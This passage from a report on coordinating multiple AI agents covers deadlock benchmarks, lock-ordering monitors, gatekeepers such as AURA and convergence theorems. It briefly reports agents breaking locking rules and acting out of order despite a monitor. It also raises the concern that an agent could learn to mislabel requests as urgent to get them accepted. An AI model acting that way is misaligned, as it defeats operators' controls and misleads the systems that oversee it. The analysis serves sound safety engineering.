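With one round of discussion, agents sent their messages at the same time as they acted, so neighbours read the messages a step too late. With three rounds, the agents finished their discussion before anyone acted. The improvement may therefore come from the timing of the messages as much as from their number. Using three rounds also required four to five times as many calls to the model.

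The study calls the odd-even rule "resource ordering", but the rule gives the philosophers different roles instead of numbering the forks. Even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. A circle can form only if everyone holds the fork on the same side, so the rule prevents deadlock as long as every agent obeys it. Occasional waiting only makes a circle less likely, and the philosophers missed many meals because of it. The private random numbers given to the agents choosing between servers broke symmetry in a similar way. Each zero in the table comes from 20 runs, which is too few to rule out a true deadlock rate of up to about 16 per cent.

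### What DPBench counted as deadlock

DPBench recorded a deadlock when every philosopher was hungry and held exactly one fork. This state was not necessarily permanent, because any philosopher could have released its fork at the next step. The original design ended the run at that point, so nobody could observe whether one would. Releasing might not have helped, since five identical agents could all put down their forks and then all pick them up again. Engineers call this a *livelock*, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

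The revised study also counted some timed-out runs as deadlocks. This explains why Claude appeared to deadlock in 60 per cent of runs even when the agents took turns. Claude's agents spent about 36 per cent of their actions waiting, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini, and the runs reached the time limit without any agent ever holding two forks. The agents failed to make progress, but they did not form a full circle in which each waited for the next.

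The models also rank differently by meals per step than by deadlock rate. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok produced more meals per step than random play. However, this rate covers only the steps before a run ended, so a group that ate quickly and then deadlocked could still score well.

With ten philosophers instead of five, deadlock fell from 90 to 10 per cent for Gemini and from 76.7 to 16.7 per cent for Llama. Hasan and BusiReddyGari treat a larger group as one of three ways to prevent the failure. But random play, which involves no coordination at all, also fell from 13.3 per cent to zero. Around a table, the only possible circle includes everyone, and more people are less likely to make the same choice. If each of N agents independently takes its left fork with probability q and its right fork otherwise, the chance that all of them choose the same side is

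qᴺ + (1 − q)ᴺ.

For q = 0.9, this is 59 per cent with five agents and 35 per cent with ten, although the agents behave identically. The lower rate may therefore reflect the shape of the table rather than better coordination. On shared infrastructure, two agents that need the same two locks can deadlock however many others are present, and adding agents creates more such pairs.

### Results for newer models

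Developers have since replaced the models tested in DPBench. In June 2026, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested some of the successors. The agents now took turns, in an order shuffled every round, and each had only five turns. A meal takes three turns, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so a group of five could eat at most five meals. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

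| Model | Deadlock (%) | Meals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.2 never deadlocked in DPBench when its five agents took turns without messages, whereas GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of such runs in the new test. The two tests differ too much for these figures to show whether newer models coordinate better. The new prompt numbered the forks and included a warning that everyone holding one fork would cause a deadlock. The agents therefore had the information they needed to pick up forks in a fixed order, but many groups still deadlocked. As in DPBench, the run ended when the agents deadlocked, even though they could have put their forks down.

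Mistral's agents usually avoided deadlock but never ate. The study's scoring formula hid this failure because it gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. Mistral averaged 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87. In a related test, a small DeepSeek model scored a perfect 1.0 because the software could not read any of its replies, so its agents did nothing. An operator who monitored only for deadlock could also fail to notice that agents were getting nothing done.

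Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this score. Afterwards, it deadlocked in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 0.2 meals. They trained the model only once, so the result does not show that such training generally fails.

### Asking for an order and enforcing one

Designers can instruct agents to request resources in a fixed order, or have the program that allocates the resources refuse requests that break the order. Coffman and colleagues drew the same distinction between building the constraint into a system and relying on programmers to follow a convention. Their example was IBM's OS/360 operating system, which acquired storage, devices and data for each stage of a job in a fixed order. This prevented some deadlocks between stages, but programs could also lock resources through a separate facility that did not impose the order, so they could still end up waiting for each other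 in a circle.

A resource manager can enforce the order with a simple admission rule:

grant resource r only if r is higher than every resource the agent already holds; otherwise refuse.

Like any admission rule, it applies to every kind of agent, but it protects only the resources that the manager controls, as the IBM example shows.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much stricter control helps language-model agents. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write coordination plans for 48 simulated tasks, such as building software or running a laboratory. A program then searched every possible sequence of events, within set limits, for deadlocks and other faults, and the model repaired any that the program found. The plans for all nine tasks that involved only locks, including the dining philosophers, passed at the first attempt because the model had the agents take locks in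 a fixed order.

Agents running GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then carried out the tasks under four arrangements, with 432 runs of each.

| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock (%) | Runs that met every objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only chat with one another | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Agents have the checked plan in their prompts | 21.1 | 69.7 |
| A monitor also rejects locks and messages outside the plan | 8.8 | 81.5 |
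| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 4.5 | 44.7 |

The search found no deadlock in the checked plan within its limits, yet more than a fifth of the groups that had the plan only in their prompts still got stuck. The monitor blocked locks and messages that were not in the plan, but it did not check the order in which agents used them. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8 per cent to agents that took steps out of order. Gemini's perfect record with the odd-even rule in DPBench is therefore weak evidence that instructions are enough, since that task was much simpler and had no injected faults.

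The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but finished far fewer tasks than the monitor. The mediator could not adapt the plan when a tool failed unexpectedly, whereas agents with more freedom could often work around the problem.

Another way to enforce coordination is to write the whole workflow in a restricted programming language. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which the developer specifies the sender and receiver of each message, and no valid program can deadlock. The guarantee covers only the exchange of messages, so a call to a model may still never finish.

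### Agents that do not let go

A fixed order does not help if an agent never releases what it holds. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had coding agents claim tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor reports in another account of this work that agents also tried to lock or unlock the file when the rules did not allow it.

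Databases face the same problem, but their operations usually last milliseconds. If two operations deadlock, the database cancels one, undoes its changes and runs it again. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard database locking method on language-model agents in ten workloads where they needed the same resources. Each agent kept its locks until it finished its whole task, which could take minutes. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and the agents finished only 4 per cent faster than if they had worked one after another.

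Cancelling an agent is also harder than dropping a packet or undoing a database operation. By the time a deadlock occurs, the agent may already have changed a live system, and the lock manager has no record of how to reverse the change.

Lyu and colleagues therefore built a system in which agents do not wait for locks, which removes the circle of waiting agents. Each action that changes something comes with an instruction for undoing it. When one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan is still valid and repairs the affected steps. The system undoes and reapplies changes that happened in the wrong order. The agents worked 1.4 times as fast as they would have one after another, and their results were correct almost as often. However, correctness now depends partly on the agents' judgement. With an inexpensive DeepSeek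 model, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered in about 5 per cent of trials.

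## Which coordination guarantees carry over to learned agents

Coordination guarantees differ in how much they depend on the agents' behaviour. A lock manager that refuses out-of-order requests prevents deadlock whatever program sends them, whereas a system that leaves agents to repair their own plans works only as well as their judgement allows. Each guarantee rests on premises about what the agents want, how they react, or what the shared system permits. Replacing a fixed rule with a learned agent doesn't invalidate the proof, but it may make a premise false or impossible to check.

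### What each guarantee assumes

The table compares ten guarantees from the earlier cases.

| Guarantee | Premise | What it promises | Can anyone verify the premise for a learned agent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims: potential function | Agents improve one at a time, and every improvement lowers one shared total | The agents reach an equilibrium | Rarely, because a trained agent may pass up an improvement | Language-model drivers seldom took the faster road |
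| Aims: no dispute wheel | No ring of agents in which each prefers a route through the next | One stable outcome, whatever the timing | Only if the preferences are on a written list that the system applies | Proofs for internet routing; no tests with learned agents |
| Reactions: small steps relative to delay | Gain times delay stays below a limit | Small disturbances die out | Only by measurement, for the conditions tested | A new report layout changed how language models reacted |
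| Reactions: AIMD | All senders follow compatible rules and receive the same signals | Equal shares of a link | Not if training can override the rule | Orca contains a descendant of AIMD but shared unfairly |
| Reactions: common utility function | All senders adjust their rates to raise the same score | Equal rates on one link | Designers can agree on a reward, but not on how training turns out | Astraea's senders shared unfairly outside their training range |
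| Shared system: fair queuing | The link can tell flows apart | No flow can take another's share | Not needed | Probably made Astraea look fairer in emulated tests |
| Shared system: enforced order | One manager controls every lock | No circle of waiting agents | Not needed | Stricter control reduced deadlock among language-model agents |
| Shared system: feasibility checks and waiting times | Every change passes through one gatekeeper, and the wait exceeds the loop delay | Settings stay within limits and eventually settle | Not needed for the limits, but needed for settling | AURA, tested with two fixed-rule agents |
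| Shared system: atomic check | The data store compares versions and writes in one step | An old plan never replaces a newer one | Not needed | Follows from the rule; AWS's Enactors lacked it |
| Shared system: rate limit | The system caps the total change per round | Each swing has a maximum size | Not needed | Part of xTRUCE, tested with two language models |

### Why aims and reactions are hard to certify

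A road network has a potential function no matter who is driving, because the function depends only on how travel times rise with traffic. But the proof of convergence also assumes that agents change routes one at a time, and that an agent changes when another route would be faster. Both assumptions failed in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, where 50 agents running a GPT model chose between two roads for 60 rounds.

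The roads were the same throughout, and only the information given to the agents changed. Without a traffic report, the agents knew only their own past travel times. About 99 per cent of them changed roads every morning, so the crowd jumped back and forth. When they received a tip and a warning that others had the same tip, the crowd stayed on one road. Any single agent could have shortened its journey by switching, but agents did so only about 7 per cent of the time. In representative runs, numerical travel reports damped the swings, and the tip without the warning nearly balanced traffic across the roads.

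A router's preferences are easier to check than a language model's because the router applies a written list, while the model has no such list and its choices can change with its prompt. An operator could keep the list, let the agent propose changes to it, and look for dispute wheels before any router uses the new version. The guarantee would then depend on a check in the shared system instead of an assumption about the agent's aims, but this works only where one party can see all the lists.

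Premises about how agents react are no easier to establish. Engineers can calculate limits on a single neural network's output, but stability depends on the combined reaction of all the agents, including those run by other companies. For language models, engineers have to measure the reaction, and the measurement may not stay valid. For example, Ezaki and colleagues moved most of their agents from one server to the other by changing the layout of a status report.

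No single way of reacting to congestion is best, even for fixed rules. *Contracts* (2025) describes a congestion controller by the curve that relates the congestion it observes to the sending rate it treats as fair. If the rate is inversely proportional to the signal, as in Copa, 100 senders produce a signal 100 times as strong as one sender. With a steeper, exponential curve, the signal grows only with the logarithm of the number of senders. Steeper curves keep congestion lower and work over a wider range of speeds, but they make the rates more sensitive to noise and can make sharing less fair. Senders with different curves would choose different rates in response to the same signal, so someone has to choose one compromise curve for all of them. Companies that train their controllers separately have no particular reason to arrive at the same curve.

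### Checks that ignore how agents decide

Checks in the shared system carry over most directly, because they rely on assumptions about a link, a lock manager or a database that the operator can inspect. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) gives a simple example, built in simulation and on a physical 5G testbed. One app limits the resource blocks available to a slice, and another guarantees a minimum number to one user in that slice. If the limit is 20 blocks and the guarantee is 25, no allocation can satisfy both. A gatekeeper can reject any guarantee above the limit, and any limit below the guarantee, without information about how either app chose its number.

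Such checks mainly guarantee that certain things never happen, such as the cap falling below the quotas or an old plan replacing a newer one. Whether the system settles may still depend on the agents. Natanzi and Tang prove convergence for AURA by treating the admitted changes as a sequence of best responses. But a learned agent could instead raise a quota by two blocks, lower it ten seconds later, and repeat this indefinitely. If there is room under the cap, every change would pass AURA's feasibility check, its eight-second waiting time and its minimum step.

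An engineer could rule this out for a fixed rule by reading the program. With a learned agent, AURA can't rule it out, but the waiting time limits the damage by allowing at most one quota change every eight seconds. Therefore, only the guarantees about forbidden states and maximum rates of change carry over without conditions.

### What the checks cost

A gatekeeper works only if every change has to pass through it, so someone needs authority over all the agents' access. A mobile operator has that authority over its own cells, and a cloud company over its own databases. No one has it over the routes between internet companies, or over both a cloud and the power grid its failures can spread to.

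The gatekeeper also depends on what agents declare. In AURA, a proposal states the change to the shared settings and a priority class. Because the gatekeeper makes the change itself, an agent cannot misstate the new quota. But it could label a routine request as urgent, and might learn to do so if it is trained to get its proposals accepted. An operator can reduce this risk by assigning the classes itself, or by checking claims of excessive delay against its own measurements. Side effects are harder to verify, because both the agent and the gatekeeper may be unable to predict how a new setting will affect other users.

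Rejected agents can retry indefinitely. AURA returns the condition that a proposal violated, so that "a well-behaved agent re-observes rather than blindly re-proposes", but this assumes that the agent is well-behaved. If many agents retry at once, the gatekeeper may suffer the kind of congestion collapse that disabled AWS's server manager. It therefore needs its own limit on proposals, such as a longer wait after each rejection. Repeated rejection can also mean that the agents' targets cannot all be met together, which a person has to resolve.

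A stable system can also be inefficient. A gatekeeper that rejected every proposal would keep the settings constant, even if they were poor. AURA steadied the shared settings, but Natanzi and Tang acknowledge that it did not improve the protected slice's record of meeting its delay target. Nine agents that always chose the same server would not oscillate, but they would leave the other server idle.

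### Agents that do not know one another's aims

Several theorems limit how far designers can avoid these drawbacks by building agents that settle by themselves on any system.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied players who can observe one another's strategies but not one another's payoffs, and called their behaviour *uncoupled*. This fits agents from different companies, since a company can observe what a competitor's agent does more easily than why it does it. They proved that no uncoupled rule reaches the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. The theorem covers deterministic rules that work in continuous time, change strategies smoothly, and depend only on the current state. It does not assume that the players are selfish or rational.

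One of their proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player wants to do the opposite of the next, much like the networks in the Bad Gadget, but here the players can choose at random. In the only equilibrium, each player takes each action with 50 per cent probability. If one of player 3's payoffs rises from 1 to 1.5, player 1's equilibrium probabilities shift to 60 and 40 per cent, although player 1's own payoffs have not changed.

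Suppose player 1 is at 60 per cent and the others are at 50. Player 1 should stay there if player 3's payoff is 1.5 and return to 50 per cent if it is 1, but it cannot tell which game it is in. A rule that works in the first game makes player 1 stay, so it also makes player 1 stay in the second. The same argument applies to the other players, so none of them corrects its own deviation. The rates at which small deviations grow or shrink in different directions then add up to zero. The equilibrium is unstable because the deviations cannot shrink in every direction.

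*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that relies on randomness and two rounds of memory. It applies to games with an equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action. A player repeats its action if no player changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise it chooses at random. The players eventually reach an equilibrium and stay there. Remembering only one round is not enough in general to guarantee this.

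This search can be very slow. With two options per agent and a single equilibrium, five agents would need roughly a thousand rounds on average, and ten would need about a million. At one round a minute, a million rounds take two years, and the agents would be changing live settings at random for most of that time. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in some games with two actions per player, any uncoupled rule, however clever, needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even to get close to an equilibrium.

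Agents may reach equilibrium more reliably in typical games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) considers all games without ties that have an equilibrium in definite actions. When there are many more players than actions, a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of these games. Each player moves to its best response with some probability and otherwise keeps its current action. Games with a potential function, by contrast, are extremely rare. The paper does not address how long convergence takes, and infrastructure games are not drawn at random. The Bad Gadget, for example, has no equilibrium in definite actions, so the result does not cover it.

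Agents can also coordinate by communicating. Uncoupled rules can reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' actions are coordinated as if by a shared signal and no player gains by departing from its assigned action. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green has no reason to stop if the others see red. Hart and Mas-Colell also note exceptions for special families of games, such as two-player games with a potential function, where a player's own payoffs reveal something about the other's.

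### Agents that act at different times

Unpredictable timing causes a separate problem. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, proved that a system with two or more stable states can keep changing forever if each agent remembers only a fixed number of recent steps and bases its choice on the others' actions but not on its own. Best response meets both conditions if agents always break ties the same way. The theorem applies even when no agent fails, every agent sees every action immediately, and agents choose partly at random. It shows that some starting state and order of moves prevent convergence, but it does not show that such an order is likely.

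Both conditions are necessary. Suppose two agents choose between x and y, and each keeps its current choice unless both have chosen x, in which case it switches to y. This system has three stable states, but the agents always settle because each takes its own action into account. Unlimited memory can also restore convergence. The agents in the two-server experiments could see their own earlier requests, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

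Limiting how long agents can go without acting can prevent instability in some systems. In one example, each of ten agents chooses x if the other nine do, and y otherwise. The system is stable when all choose x or all choose y. But if neighbouring pairs take turns around a ring, a single y can circulate forever. This cannot happen if every agent acts at least once in every eight steps. An operator could enforce such a schedule from outside.

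Testing may not reveal how often agents must act for a system to settle. Jaggard and colleagues proved that some systems always settle when every agent acts at least once in every r steps, but can fail to settle when the limit is r + 1, where r is exponentially large in the number of agents. Even when every agent's rule is fully known, deciding whether a system always settles is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

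Learners that minimise regret keep their guarantees when they act at different times, as long as none waits longer than a fixed limit. But those guarantees apply to averages, and the learners on two links had good average shares even while traffic swung from one link to the other.

### Agents that know everything

Knowing everyone's payoffs is not enough to guarantee that players settle at an equilibrium in every game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied rules that can use every player's payoffs to choose the next move. The rules had to be continuous and deterministic, and could consider only the current state of play, not its history. For one two-player game, a variant of rock, paper, scissors, they showed that no such rule has exactly the equilibria as its long-run outcomes. From some starting points, the players cycle, stop somewhere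 that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

This is because the equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the set of all strategies is a solid shape without holes. No continuous movement can bring every point of the solid onto the loop, just as nobody can pull a rubber disc entirely onto its rim without tearing it.

The game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which a slight change would remove. For games without such ties, a suitable rule always exists, but the known constructions require the players to find an equilibrium first, which may take impractically long. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. The conjecture remains open in general, but *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) supports it for three families of rules. It shows that if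 a step of such a rule could be computed quickly in every game, problems that most computer scientists consider hard would become easy.

The obstacle remains even if we accept an approximate equilibrium. If the margin of error is small enough, then for a range of games around the original one, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule has exactly the approximate equilibria as its long-run outcomes.

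Language-model agents can use randomness, memory and messages, so these theorems don't apply to many of them. Convergence is therefore possible for those agents but not guaranteed. The theorems rule out an agent that converges in every possible system, but a designer who knows the particular system can still build agents that converge in it.

### Is the risk new?

Hammond and colleagues argue that groups of advanced agents pose risks distinct from those of single agents or simpler technology. One reason, according to SIPRI, is that language-model agents are hard to interpret and may respond differently to the same input, whereas earlier autonomous systems followed known rules. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, published on Schneier on Security in November 2025, warns that millions of agents could cause a cascade even if each does exactly what it should.

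The opposing view is that established control and distributed-systems engineering is enough if operators apply it. Fong-Jones's description of the November 2026 outages as a decades-old kind of cascade lends some support to this view. Natanzi and Tang partly agree with both sides. They call the situation with AI agents "qualitatively different" because conflicts emerge while the agents are running, but they describe their theory as "not new mathematics". Their waiting times are a standard tool for stabilising systems that switch between modes of operation.

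The properties said to make AI agents new have different effects on coordination. Guarantees that depend on reading an agent's rules are lost when those rules are opaque. But groups of agents can be hard to predict even when their rules are readable, as the results on NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems show. Variation in agents' answers can help, since the agents choosing between two servers did badly mainly because their answers were too similar.

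Similarity between agents has the strongest direct evidence. Identical language-model agents crowded one server, and nearly all the drivers changed roads together. Ezaki and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which reasoning agents received a shared identifier, applied the same kind of threshold rule to it, and all made the same choice. Identical routers also synchronized in 1988, and supporters of the engineering view can point out that random timing separated them. However, two of the four models tested with private random numbers made almost no use of them. Assigned places or an enforced rule would be more dependable.

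The evidence that adaptation can cause instability is mostly mathematical. Simple learners can cycle or become chaotic, but the AURA agents did not learn, and the two-server agents carried nothing over between episodes. There is even less evidence that speed can cause instability. Language models often act more slowly than the software they might replace, as the congestion controller built on GPT-4o-mini did, though they may still act faster than people can intervene.

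The engineering view doesn't fully address learned agents that share state. Belter and Głąbowski point to the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple, safe controller takes over when an advanced one behaves dangerously. This can protect a system from one learned agent. If several agents share state, though, their backup controllers could also conflict, and Belter and Głąbowski found no unified method for such combinations. The AWS outage also shows how hard it can be for operators to apply a known safeguard fully. One company controlled all the programs and already used atomic writes, but it compared plan versions outside those writes.

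On this evidence, shared systems still fail mostly in old ways. But operators can no longer establish some guarantees by reading an agent's rules, and agents with different owners may now act alike because they run the same model.

### Who has a reason to comply

Internet networks mostly follow Gao and Rexford's conditions because breaking them usually costs money. Operators of AI agents may face the opposite incentive. Suppose ten companies run agents on the same system. Making one agent react more slowly costs its owner $1 million a year in lost performance but saves each of the ten companies, including the owner, $300,000 in outages. The group gains $2 million overall, but the owner loses $700,000.

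The owner of the shared system is better placed to require checks, because it bears much of the harm from an outage and can make the checks a condition of access. It does not have to persuade each company to slow its agents down. This is a second reason to put checks in the shared system, besides the difficulty of certifying learned agents.

The incentives are weaker where there is no single owner. The Schneier on Security article argues that organisations will pay to protect themselves from hostile agents, or from their own agents going wrong, but that preventing systemic failures falls to governments. It suggests that governments require or encourage developers to test how different models interact and publish the results, since companies may be reluctant to share data with one another. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments, with bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union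 and the industry's Frontier Model Forum coordinating the work. Neither source measures what operators spend on preventing systemic failures.

Agents that protect their own systems can also pass a problem on to others. In the article's fictional cascade of July 2028, a fault at one provider leads its customers' agents to start servers at other cloud companies. Agents there mistake the surge for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The lockout is an admission rule that protects each cloud, but it shifts the load to a system whose owner had no part in the decision.
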